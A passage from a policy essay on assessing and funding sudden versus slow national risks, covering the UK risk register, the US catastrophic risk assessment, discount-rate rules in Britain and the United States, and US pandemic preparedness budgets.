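However, the score will often stay the same because the register's likelihood bands are so wide. If a chronic risk makes an acute one 50% more likely, and the acute risk is equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, the increase will move it into the next band only about one time in four. Climate change could make floods, heatwaves and wildfires considerably more likely without changing any of their scores, and the register has no total that would show the combined effect.

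The new rule also keeps the five-year window. The Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding and that climate change could raise the number to 8 million by 2050. That figure appears in the 2026 guide, but a flood score covering the next five years can reflect only the first part of the rise.

Departments could make the rule more useful by publishing two estimates for each acute risk, one with the chronic risk at its present level and one with the level they expect in twenty years. Readers could then add up the differences across the entries that a chronic risk affects. The total would still omit harm outside emergencies, but it would show how much of the country's acute risk comes from each chronic risk.

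The two documents also have different uses. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published with the new register, the government uses the classified risk assessment to develop plans for the most severe risks. The report describes the *Chronic Risks Analysis* more loosely, as helping people plan for underlying trends. The report's short section on longer-term challenges discusses supply chains, hostile states and AI, but does not mention climate change or antimicrobial resistance. Without scores for comparing slow risks, officials can easily favour those in the news.

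Since 2025 one Cabinet Office directorate has handled both long-term resilience and crisis response. This could help officials apply the lessons of one to the other. But the progress report lists eight incidents from the past year that needed a cross-government response, including three storms, two terrorist attacks and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. Staff who deal with emergencies this often may have little time for problems that develop over twenty years.

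### The thirty-year assessment in the United States

The United States put a much longer horizon into law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to jointly oversee a study of the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of "events or incidents" serious enough to set back human civilization worldwide, and existential risk as a risk that could cause human extinction.

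The department turned to RAND, a research organization that runs a centre on the department's behalf. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards and considers whether each risk is likely to change in the next decade.

| Hazard | Estimated likelihood | Change over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Constant or falling |
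| Asteroid or comet | A city-sized disaster about every 100 years; a global one about every 10 million | Constant or falling |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure, but strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase | Rising |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
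| AI | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

A longer horizon makes some rare events easier to notice. The chance of a supereruption is about 0.03% over five years, well inside the lowest band of the UK register, and about 0.2% over thirty years, where the second band begins. A longer horizon does not settle the chance of nuclear war, because expert estimates differ by far more than a change of horizon could explain.

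Willis and colleagues described the consequences of each hazard under four headings instead of combining their findings into a single score. The headings were deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, which includes health and control over one's surroundings. For the last three, they also considered how widely the damage would spread and whether it would last for years, decades or centuries. Their assessment therefore accounts for slow recovery, which a matrix of likelihood and impact leaves out.

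Willis and colleagues then placed hazards on a chart by the geographic extent of the consequences and the quality of the evidence. They recommend that governments make plans where the evidence is good. Where it is poor, they recommend research, along with strategies that allow for irreducible uncertainty. Because the chart does not require a common estimate of likelihood, it can include both asteroids and climate change, but it does not show which deserves more money.

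The assessment accounts for change mainly by judging whether a risk is rising or falling, which the UK register's matrix does not show. Willis and colleagues attribute changes in risk to four factors: the speed and nature of technological change, the maturity of international governance, failures of human development that could destabilize societies, and interactions among the hazards themselves. The assessment as a whole looks ahead thirty years, but the Act requires a judgement about the direction of change only for the next decade. A risk that will stay level until the late 2030s and then climb steeply could therefore count as stable, even if protection against it takes fifteen years to build.

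A long horizon also does not guarantee that an assessment will include slow risks. The six hazards include "rapid and severe" climate change but not antimicrobial resistance. Even if resistance were on the list, the scale for deaths would understate it, because it counts fatalities "within a few years" rather than over the full thirty-year horizon. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that resistance directly kills a little over a million people a year, which would put it in the lowest category, "millions or fewer". But if annual deaths rise steadily to the forecast 1.91 million in 2050, the total from 2021 onwards will exceed 40 million, enough for the next category up.

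According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the assessment was published around the end of October 2024, nearly two years after the Act became law. It met only the first of the Act's requirements. The Act also calls for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe, which officials must add to each of the federal government's joint operational plans. FEMA and its parent department must then test the strategy in a national exercise and revise it based on the results. The UK's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has no such required steps, though the government intends to publish another edition before the end of this Parliament. The American design is stronger on paper because it links the assessment to a plan and a test of that plan. But these later steps concern the response to a catastrophe, which is of limited use against a risk that people can reduce only beforehand.

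### One survey, two horizons

National assessments differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the time horizon. A survey in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) isolates it better because the same respondents judged the same list of risks over two-year and ten-year horizons.

Survey respondents ranked risks very differently over ten years than over two. Extreme weather rose from fourth to first, according to Outlook Business' *Extreme Weather Still Among Biggest Long-Term Threat, Says Report*. Adverse outcomes of AI rose the most, from 30th to fifth, according to Atelier Horizons' summary of the survey. Biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems ranked second and third over ten years, and five of the ten highest long-term risks were environmental.

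An institution that prepared only for the top ten risks would therefore prepare for AI if it used the ten-year list but not if it used the two-year list, even though both lists came from the same people and the same evidence. The ten-year list is the relevant one for AI safety measures that take five years to develop, because it would be too late to start them once AI reached the top of a two-year list.

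The survey measures perception, however, and cannot show how large any of these risks is. Respondents may know little about many of the hazards. Willis and colleagues also cite research in which delayed effects, dread and unfamiliarity, not just expected deaths, influenced how people perceived a risk. A high ten-year rank for AI may reflect a considered view of where the technology is going, or unease about something new.

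Ranks also don't show how far apart the risks are. If many risks in the middle of the list have similar average ratings, a small rise in concern could move one of them up many places. A risk can also climb because others fall. Extreme weather could rank first on the ten-year horizon only because respondents expect today's political and economic conflicts to ease.

The World Economic Forum also asks more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about the most severe threats to their own countries, but only over the next two years. A government that used these national results to set its priorities would have only a short-term view. It would do better to ask its own experts about both the short and long horizons and compare their answers with the lead times of the measures it could take.

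## Comparing sudden and slow risks on one scale

A rank or a score cannot show whether a slow risk deserves half as much money as a sudden one or twice as much. Economists approach that question by converting each hazard into a single sum of money, the present value of its expected losses. They multiply the loss in each future year by its probability, mark the result down according to how far away the year is, and add up the years:

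PV = Σ pₜLₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ, from t = 1 to T

In the formula, *t* is the number of years from now and *T* is the last year the appraisal covers. *pₜ* is the chance that the hazard strikes in year *t*, and *Lₜ* is the loss if it does. Appraisers can take *pₜ* from a risk register after converting its likelihoods to yearly chances. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly percentage by which future losses count for less. At 3%, a £1 loss counts as 97p today if it happens next year and 31p if it happens in 40 years.

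### One sudden hazard and one slow one

This comparison uses two invented hazards. Hazard A is sudden. In each of the next 40 years it has a 2% chance of causing a £100 billion loss, and it can strike more than once, so its expected loss is £2 billion a year. Hazard B is slow. It does no visible harm for decades, then is certain to cause a £100 billion loss in year 40.

| Discount rate | Hazard A, sudden (£bn) | Hazard B, slow (£bn) | A divided by B |
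|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 100 | 0.8 |
| 1.5% | 60 | 55 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 55 | 45 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 46 | 31 | 1.5 |
| 3.5% | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 7% | 27 | 7 | 4.0 |

Without discounting, the slow hazard is worse. The two are equal at a discount rate of about 1.1%, and at any higher rate the sudden hazard is worse because its expected losses start next year. Raising the rate from 1.5% to 7% cuts the present value of expected losses by a little over half for the sudden hazard and by almost nine-tenths for the slow one.

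Other assumptions can matter as much as the discount rate. If the sudden hazard could strike only once, perhaps because the first disaster would destroy everything at risk, its present value at 1.5% would be £43 billion, below the slow hazard's £55 billion. The slow hazard's present value would be zero in an appraisal that stopped at year 30.

The smaller risk can also be the better one to spend money on. At a 3% discount rate, spending £20 billion to prevent half the losses from the sudden hazard would bring a net gain of about £3 billion, while spending £10 billion to prevent all the losses from the slow one would bring about £21 billion. An appraiser therefore needs to know how well each measure works and what it costs, as well as how large the risk is.

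### The rates governments prescribe

The UK Treasury sets its discount rate in the Green Book, its guidance on appraising public spending. For more than twenty years, the rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project. According to the Treasury, it was 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125.

The 3.5% came from a formula called the Ramsey rule, *r* = δ + μ*g* + *L*. The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the extra weight people give to having something sooner, and the Treasury put it at 0.5%. The second term allows for future people being richer. It multiplies *g*, the expected growth in consumption per person (2%), by μ, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. The Treasury set μ at 1. The last term, *L*, added 1% for the risk that a catastrophe would wipe out a project's benefits. That addition makes sense for a railway but much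 less for a project meant to prevent the catastrophe.

In December 2025 the government asked two economists to review the discount rate. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended 3% for most projects, with a 2% risk-free rate plus 1% for risk. They cut expected growth to 1.5% a year, raised μ to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point for rare economic disasters, since the prospect of a disaster is a reason to save. This gave a risk-free rate of 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance.

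The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026), and the chancellor confirmed the new rate of 3% in the autumn Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years. The cut raises the value of the sudden hazard by 8% and that of the slow one by 21%.

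Freeman and Groom also proposed a rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance, projects that pay off most when society is doing worst. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. An extra pound does more good in a disaster because people are poorer. With μ at 1.25, a pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone whose income has halved. The 1.5% rate is only a recommendation, so an appraiser would need to check the Treasury's formal response to the review before using it.

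The reasoning is sound, but a lower discount rate is an awkward way to apply it. A pandemic would make people poorer by the same amount whether it struck next year or in 40 years. But cutting the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% raises the value of preventing next year's loss by only 1.5%, and the value of preventing the later one by 80%. Freeman and Groom point out that appraisers can make the same kind of adjustment directly to the benefits. That would be better for sudden disasters, because the increase would depend on how badly off people were, not on the date.

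The proposal could also widen the gap between sudden and slow risks. Work against antimicrobial resistance saves lives in good years and bad, so it may not count as social insurance. If pandemic preparedness qualified for a 1.5% discount rate and work on resistance stayed at 3%, the sudden hazard in the example would be worth £60 billion and the slow one £31 billion, a ratio of nearly 2 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 if both were discounted at 3%. However, some slow risks might also qualify, and Freeman and Groom note that climate economists have long used similar reasoning.

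For risks to life, how health is discounted matters more than the cut in the headline rate. The Green Book had a separate 1.5% rate for health, on the grounds that a year of healthy life does not become less valuable as people get richer. Freeman and Groom would use the standard rate instead and raise the monetary value of health each year, perhaps by 2%. If all the losses in the example were deaths, valued at £100 billion in today's terms, the sudden hazard would be worth £66 billion at 3% and the slow one £68 billion, reversing their ranking. An appraiser who adopted the new rate for health but forgot to raise the value of a life each year would therefore seriously understate slow risks.

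Pure time preference is also disputed on moral grounds. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* argues for a rate of zero, because any higher figure favours the present generation over later ones. Freeman and Groom kept 0.5% and suggested that long projects report their undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people can discuss fairness separately. Removing the 0.5% would raise the slow hazard from £31 billion to £37 billion, still well below the sudden hazard's £50 billion.

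#### The United States

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) recommends discount rates for regulatory analysis in Circular A-4. In the 2003 edition, OMB told agencies to show results at both 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflects what savers earn on government bonds, and the higher one is an estimate of the average return on private investment. In November 2023 OMB adopted a default of 2%, down from 3%, according to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In early 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked that edition and reinstated the 2003 one, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Under the restored guidance, the sudden hazard looks one and a half times as bad as the slow one at 3% and four times as bad at 7%.

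The argument for a 7% discount rate is that money the government takes from the private sector could have earned a return there. The UK used this approach, called the social opportunity cost, until 2003. But Freeman and Groom estimate that public projects of average risk should earn only about 1.9 percentage points more than the risk-free return. With their risk-free rate of 2%, the total is 3.9%, which suggests that 7% is too high, at least in Britain, even if one accepts the argument.

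The US government uses other discount rates for other kinds of spending. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) set a rate of 3.25% for water projects in fiscal year 2026. A flood loss 40 years away therefore counted for 28 cents on the dollar in planning a dam, but could count for as little as 7 cents in assessing a building regulation. OMB (2026) also publishes yearly rates for leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies, and warns agencies not to use them for regulation or for cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

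Even small technical choices change the present value of a distant loss. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the discount rate rose from 1.7% in the 2023 draft to 2.0% in the final version. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023), part of its guidance on public investment, explains a difference of the same size. OMB started with a real bond yield of 1.7% and added 0.3 points to switch to another measure of inflation. That switch alone reduces the present value of a loss in year 40 by 11%.

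### Lead time and the point of no return

The calculations so far assume that protection works as soon as someone pays for it, but the hazard can strike before the protection is ready. If the hazard has a 2% chance of striking each year and the protection takes five years to prepare, the probability that the hazard strikes first is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If the protection takes ten years, the probability is about 18%.

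Lead time also limits the value of protection. About £9 billion of the sudden hazard's £46 billion in losses, discounted at 3%, falls in the first five years. A defence that takes five years to build cannot prevent those losses, so even a perfect one started today is worth at most £37 billion. Starting a year later reduces that by another £1.7 billion, because year six would also be unprotected.

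For a slow hazard, protection must be in place before the damage is locked in, meaning that no later action can prevent it. This can happen long before anyone sees the damage, as when a worker inhales asbestos fibres. If the loss from hazard B in year 40 is locked in by year 20, and protection takes ten years to build, work must begin by year 10, thirty years before the loss.

Present values do not reflect this deadline, so a government that relies on them alone can miss it. Suppose the finance ministry can fund one large defence a year and always chooses the hazard with the highest present value. Each year a new sudden hazard like A comes up for funding, with a present value of £46 billion. The slow hazard's present value starts at £31 billion and grows by 3% a year as its date gets closer, so it overtakes the others in year 14, four years after the deadline. By then the ministry has lost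 the chance to prevent a £100 billion loss, even though its choice each year was defensible.

Once damage is locked in, prevention no longer helps, though treatment or adaptation may still be worthwhile. An appraisal of a slow risk should therefore give both the date when the loss is expected and the latest date when starting prevention would still help. The second date is usually much less certain. For AI, both dates are uncertain because forecasts of when dangerous systems will arrive differ widely.

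### Reasons to wait

Delay can still be the right choice, because defences may get cheaper. Suppose a perfect defence against the sudden hazard costs £20 billion and takes five years to build. Waiting a year loses £1.7 billion of protection but saves about £0.6 billion by deferring the spending. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the price falls by about 6% in that year. Solar panel prices have fallen that fast in some years, but a government has little reason to expect the same of flood walls or hospital wards.

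Future people will probably also be richer, and so better able to pay. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, it will be 81% higher in 40 years. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound will then do a little less than half as much good as it does now. The discount rate already accounts for this, so an appraiser who discounts at 3% and then cites richer successors as a further reason for delay counts it twice. The argument for delay also fails if the hazard would make those successors poor.

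Learning is often the best reason to wait. Suppose there is only an even chance that the slow hazard is real, and that a £12 billion defence would prevent the whole loss. At a 3% discount rate, building it now has an expected net benefit of £3.3 billion. If ten years of research would show whether the hazard is real, the government could wait and build the defence only if it is, for an expected net benefit of £10.9 billion in today's money. Of the £7.5 billion gain, about £3.1 billion comes from paying later and £4.5 billion from avoiding a useless defence. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives "option value".

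This works for the slow hazard because a ten-year delay loses no protection if the damage is not yet locked in by then, although waiting until after lock-in would lose all the protection. For the sudden hazard, delay loses protection at a steady rate. Waiting ten years would forgo nearly £15 billion of protection, or about £7 billion if there were only an even chance that the hazard was real.

But an uncertain deadline changes the result. If there is about an even chance that the damage will be locked in during the ten years of research, and officials cannot tell whether it has been, waiting is no better than building the defence now. Waiting is also useful only if it produces information. Many slow hazards reveal little until symptoms appear, when the damage may already be locked in. A government that waits in such cases accepts the risk of delay and learns nothing useful. Monitoring can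 help by detecting damage before symptoms appear.

### Losses that cannot be undone

Option value is another argument for acting early. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when development would permanently destroy a natural area, the prospect of learning more is a reason to preserve it for now. For example, delaying a dam for ten years leaves time to learn whether it is worth flooding a valley that nobody could restore.

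Money spent on preventing a catastrophe usually can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but neither can what the catastrophe destroys, which is a reason to act. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the spending and the losses, and on whether the government can begin with a cheap step, such as a design or a pilot, that shortens the lead time later. For problems such as extinction and lock-in, Freeman and Groom recommend real options methods. These value each decision together with the choices it leaves open, which a single present value for "build now" omits.

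Extreme losses create another difficulty. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman presented what he called the dismal theorem. He argued that because data on catastrophes are scarce, people are unsure how widely outcomes can vary and should give more probability to extremes. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. He combined this with the standard economic assumption that an extra pound becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero.

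Suppose each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra pound 100 times as valuable. If each such fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, each adds a tenth as much as the last to the expected value of a pound set aside for the future, and the total is finite. If each is only ten times less likely, each adds ten times as much as the last, and the total has no limit. In that case, a society that followed this calculation would give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst possible future.

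William Nordhaus objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition is hard to believe, since it would also justify unlimited spending against other very unlikely disasters. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of an extra pound has a limit, the amount of spending justified is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can justify as much as a fat-tailed one.

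Weitzman accepted that a limit of this kind removes the infinity, but he replied that the answer then depends heavily on where the economist puts the limit, and that nobody has good evidence for choosing it. The theorem can't determine how much to spend, or rank two hazards if both come out as infinite. But it does show that the worst outcomes can dominate an appraisal even when they are very unlikely.

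A simple change to the slow hazard has the same effect without infinities. If there is a 1% chance that the loss in year 40 is £10 trillion instead of £100 billion, the expected loss nearly doubles. An appraiser who took *Lₜ* from a reasonable worst-case scenario in the UK register would miss this, because those scenarios leave out such unlikely extremes.

### Why large risks cannot be judged one at a time

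Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, institutions evaluate each project separately and approve it if its benefits exceed its costs. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this rule can fail when the hazards are large. If society pays heavily to prevent one catastrophe, it has less left to spend on preventing the next. Removing the first hazard also makes the future richer on average, which reduces the benefit of protecting it further.

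They measure both benefits and costs as permanent shares of consumption. Let *w* be the largest share people would give up for good to remove one hazard while the others remain, and let *c* be the share that removing it would actually cost. On its own, a hazard is worth removing if *w* is greater than *c*. To combine hazards, Martin and Pindyck convert the shares into units of wellbeing. With a common assumption about how much people dislike losses (μ = 2), each hazard has a benefit *b* = 1/(1 − *w*) − 1. These benefits add up, but the costs multiply. The best set of hazards to remove is the one with the highest value of

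(1 + sum of the *b*s) × product of the (1 − *c*)s

Suppose people would give up a third of their consumption to remove either of two hazards, and removing each costs 30% of consumption. Both projects pass the ordinary test, since 33% is more than 30%. The benefit *b* of each is 0.5.

| Hazards removed | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.00 |
| One | 1.5 × 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Both | 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.98 |

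Society should remove one hazard and live with the other. Removing both is worse than doing nothing, because it would cost 51% of consumption and people would give up only 50% to remove both. If two departments each appraised their own hazard correctly and the finance ministry approved both projects, people would be worse off than if it had approved neither.

The problem is much milder for smaller risks, though it doesn't disappear. If people would give up 1% of consumption to remove each of many hazards, and removing each one costs 0.9%, the formula implies that society should remove only twelve of them. A government can still appraise a single £46 billion hazard in the ordinary way, because that sum is a tiny share of what a large country will consume over 40 years. It needs the joint calculation when several programmes together would cost a noticeable share of national income.

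The basic model gives each hazard a constant yearly probability, so it leaves out latency, lead time and lock-in. It can show that a government should not fund every large defence, but a government that relied on it alone could postpone the defence with the nearest deadline. Appraisers should first work out what each measure can still achieve if it starts now or later, and then compare combinations of measures.

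### A checklist for appraisers

With this many assumptions, someone who wants a particular answer can usually get it. One safeguard is to fix the discount rate centrally. Freeman and Groom recommend a single rate for any given level of risk and length of time, and would stop departments from testing other rates. However, the Treasury had already added a discount-rate test to the Green Book in February 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026).

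A single official discount rate makes it harder for appraisers to choose one that gives the result they want. But when an appraisal compares a sudden risk with a slow one, readers also need to know how much the ranking depends on the rate. The appraiser can use the official rate and publish the break-even rate beside the result. In the main example the break-even rate is 1.1%, so a minister can see that only an unusually low rate would put the slow hazard first. Appraisers can also publish break-even values for other inputs, which is most useful when an input has no official value.

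| Input to state | Sign that someone chose it to fit the answer |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the hazard, and whether it is rising | The appraiser assumes a constant chance for one hazard and a rising chance for its rival, without evidence for the difference |
| Size of the loss, including the worst outcome considered | The worst outcome stops just short of one that would change the ranking |
| Whether the hazard can recur | The losses repeat after a disaster that would have left little to destroy |
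| Last year covered | The appraisal ends shortly before the slow losses begin |
| Discount rate, and growth in the value of health or nature | The rate departs from official guidance, or two similar projects have different rates |
| Share of the loss that the measure prevents | The favoured measure works perfectly, and the appraiser cites no measured returns from similar work |
| Full cost | The figure covers construction but not decades of staff and maintenance |
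| Lead time | The count starts when building begins, leaving out the years needed for approval |
| Date of lock-in | The date falls just after the proposed programme would finish, with no range around it |
| Benefit of waiting | Nobody has named the study that will settle the question or the date it will report |
| Other large risks the government plans to reduce | Each department appraises its own hazard as if it were the only one |

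## Budgeting for pandemics before and after they happen

Even when an appraisal shows that preparing for a pandemic is worth the cost, a legislature still has to approve the money, usually one year at a time. The United States is a useful case because Congress approves and publishes separate budgets for many health programmes. Since the 2001 anthrax attacks, Congress has usually made small changes to regular budgets and approved very large sums during a few emergencies.

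### Where the money comes from

Most preparedness money comes from yearly appropriations, which fund agencies for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, received $9.227 billion for its core programmes in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). Of that, $913 million was budgeted for preparedness and response. The rest funds other work, such as cancer prevention and workplace safety, but outbreak responses also rely on CDC's everyday laboratories and disease surveillance.

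Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at existing funding levels. Fiscal 2027 began with temporary funding that expires on 11 December 2026. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes a senator who expects another extension until February or March. An early House version of the temporary law barred agencies from starting new activities, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary*. That version let disaster relief and wildfire programmes spend faster but made no similar exception for epidemics. A new preparedness programme can therefore be delayed for months for reasons unrelated to its merits.

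A supplemental appropriation is money that Congress approves outside the regular budget, usually after an emergency has begun. It can be several times larger than an agency's yearly budget, but it is temporary, and a disease may have spread widely before the money arrives.

Congress has also tried funds that last longer than a year. In 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Companies had little reason to develop such products when their only likely customer was a government whose budget might shrink the following year. After the ten years, Congress went back to funding BioShield annually.

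A permanent fund adds little if lawmakers cut other funding to match. The Prevention and Public Health Fund, created in 2010, has a permanent appropriation. CDC's share of it rose by $212 million in fiscal 2026, but Congress also cut the agency's ordinary appropriation by $232 million.

Another approach is to keep a reserve. Since fiscal 2019, CDC has had an Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, which the health secretary can release without waiting for Congress when an outbreak is under way or imminent. Regular budgets have put $275 million into it over eight years. Two COVID-19 laws added $600 million in March 2020, so even this reserve got most of its money during a crisis. The balance in March 2026 was $541 million. An older reserve, the Public Health Emergency Fund, held $56,508.

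Stockpiles need money long after the first purchase because drugs and vaccines expire. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department, runs the Strategic National Stockpile. ASPR's Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop products and often buys the first supply through BioShield. Once regulators approve a product, the stockpile's own budget may have to cover replacements.

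ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that replacing products first bought through BioShield will cost $947 million in fiscal 2029, up from $126 million in 2025. The 2029 figure is more than the $750 million the administration proposed for the entire stockpile in 2026. Every successful new product raises the replacement cost. If the stockpile's budget cannot cover replacements, a product with no commercial market may go out of production, and the government would lose the money it spent developing it.

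### Why an outbreak releases money

Budget rules make it easier to pay for sudden events. In years when the law caps regular spending, an increase for one programme usually has to come out of another, but emergency money is exempt from the cap. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act defines an emergency as unanticipated, meaning sudden ("not building up over time"), urgent, unforeseen and temporary. Antimicrobial resistance clearly does not meet this definition, and a pandemic that experts have predicted for years arguably does not meet it until the outbreak begins.

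Congress and the president decide what counts as an emergency, so lawmakers can stretch the definition. But they need a reason that other lawmakers will accept, and an outbreak provides one. It also proves the threat is real and shows which agencies need money. Elections add further pressure to act.

Before an outbreak, a large request competes with everything else the health department does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, the department's discretionary funding, which Congress sets each year, was $116.4 billion for fiscal 2026, 0.2% more than the year before. ASPR estimates that BARDA needs about $12 billion more in 2027 than the administration proposed for it in 2026. If the department's total stayed level, that increase would take about a tenth of its discretionary budget.

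Emergency money can still arrive slowly. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus in February 2016, and Congress voted $1.1 billion at the end of September, after mosquitoes had begun spreading the virus in Florida. In the meantime, the health department used money left over from the Ebola response. Zika's onset was fast enough to qualify as an emergency, but much of the mosquito season had passed before the new money arrived.

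### From anthrax to the 2027 budget

In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Ari Schuler's *Billions for Biodefense* (2004) counted about $14.5 billion in federal funding for civilian biodefense from fiscal 2001 through 2004, and the president requested another $7.6 billion for 2005. Much of the money went to research, vaccines and stockpiling. CDC also gave states more than $900 million in preparedness grants in 2002.

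The next large increase came before a pandemic. In November 2005, President Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and Congress approved about $6.1 billion in two supplemental appropriations. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed fewer than 100 people, none of them in the United States, and was not spreading easily between people. But the deaths in Asia were in the news, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown how badly a poorly prepared government could fail. Congress can therefore fund preparedness in response to a warning, though it still used emergency money.

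CDC received very different amounts of money for later emergencies. The table's figures come from the Congressional Research Service, which separates emergency money from the agency's core budget, which it traces back to fiscal 2011.

| Emergency | Supplemental money that CDC received or administered | CDC's core budget in the following years |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | $2.0 billion | Mostly between $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021 |
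| Ebola, 2014–15 | $1.8 billion | Stayed in the same range |
| Zika, 2016 | $0.4 billion | Stayed in the same range |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | $25.2 billion, plus more than $40 billion in grants from other health department funds | Rose 9.0% in 2022 and 11.2% in 2023, then stayed level |

The COVID-19 total is about seven times CDC's core budget for 2026. The core budget itself rose by about 21% over two years.

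Public health experts often call this pattern a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak, then lose interest until the next one. A World Bank working group used the phrase in the title of its 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*. The supplemental appropriations fit this description well. The regular budget fits it less well, because Congress kept the increases of 2022 and 2023. Biodefense funding also stayed above its pre-2001 level. In fiscal 2025, four health agencies received $6.7 billion for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, drugs and tests.

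Neglect is easier to see after adjusting for inflation. At 3% inflation, a flat budget loses about 8% of its buying power over three years. The CDC's preparedness grants to states and some large cities total $735 million in 2026. That is less than in 2002 even without adjusting for inflation, and less than half the 2002 amount after adjusting.

Totals can also hide steep declines in particular programmes. US spending on Ebola fell by 99% in five years, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Ebola Spending Plunged 99% in Five Years Since Last Outbreak* (2026). Some decline is reasonable when an outbreak ends, because there are fewer patients to treat and contacts to trace. But monitoring and laboratory work have to continue between outbreaks for officials to catch the next one early.

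The cycle affects state and local health departments more than CDC's core budget suggests, because temporary federal money pays for some of their permanent work. The Public Health Infrastructure Grant is a five-year programme that will provide about $5 billion to hire staff and modernize data systems in 107 health departments. A single COVID-19 law provided roughly $3.5 billion of the funding for the grant and related work. When the grant ends in November 2027, the departments may have to lay off people they hired with it.

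### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the US health department said it would withdraw about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era money that CDC administered, arguing that the pandemic was over and the department should stop spending money on it. The administration also wanted states to take more responsibility for emergencies. Its fiscal 2026 budget proposed focusing CDC on infectious disease while cutting the agency's funding by about half.

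Much of this money no longer paid only for COVID-19, though it is sensible to end emergency spending once an emergency is over. In *Ready or Not*, a report from the advocacy group Trust for America's Health, McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman (2026) found that the largest part, about $8.9 billion, supported disease surveillance, laboratories and other everyday work of health departments. Courts blocked the terminations in the states that sued and in the District of Columbia, but the dispute was still unresolved at the end of the year.

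Congress rejected most of the proposed budget cuts. For fiscal 2026 it gave CDC about $9.2 billion and ASPR $3.7 billion, including $1.1 billion for BARDA, $850 million for BioShield and $1 billion for the stockpile. However, the health department had already eliminated thousands of jobs in 2025, including some at CDC and ASPR, and replacing experienced staff takes time even when funding is restored.

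Agencies also may not spend appropriated money as Congress expected. By 13 May 2026, the health department had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress responded by writing the amounts for individual CDC programmes into the 2026 law. Previously, it had listed them in an accompanying statement that agencies generally followed but that was not legally binding. The law also requires the department to notify the appropriations committees at least three days before ending a grant. The House bill for 2027 would again make the listed amounts binding, according to KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services*.

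The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would give CDC $5.485 billion for core programmes. This is a 41% cut, partly because the plan moves several large programmes to other parts of the health department. Funding for the programmes that would remain at CDC would fall by about 18% from 2026. Neither figure fully describes the effect on public health, because the plan would reduce or eliminate some of the programmes that move. It would also abolish the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which provided $1.398 billion of CDC's money in 2026.

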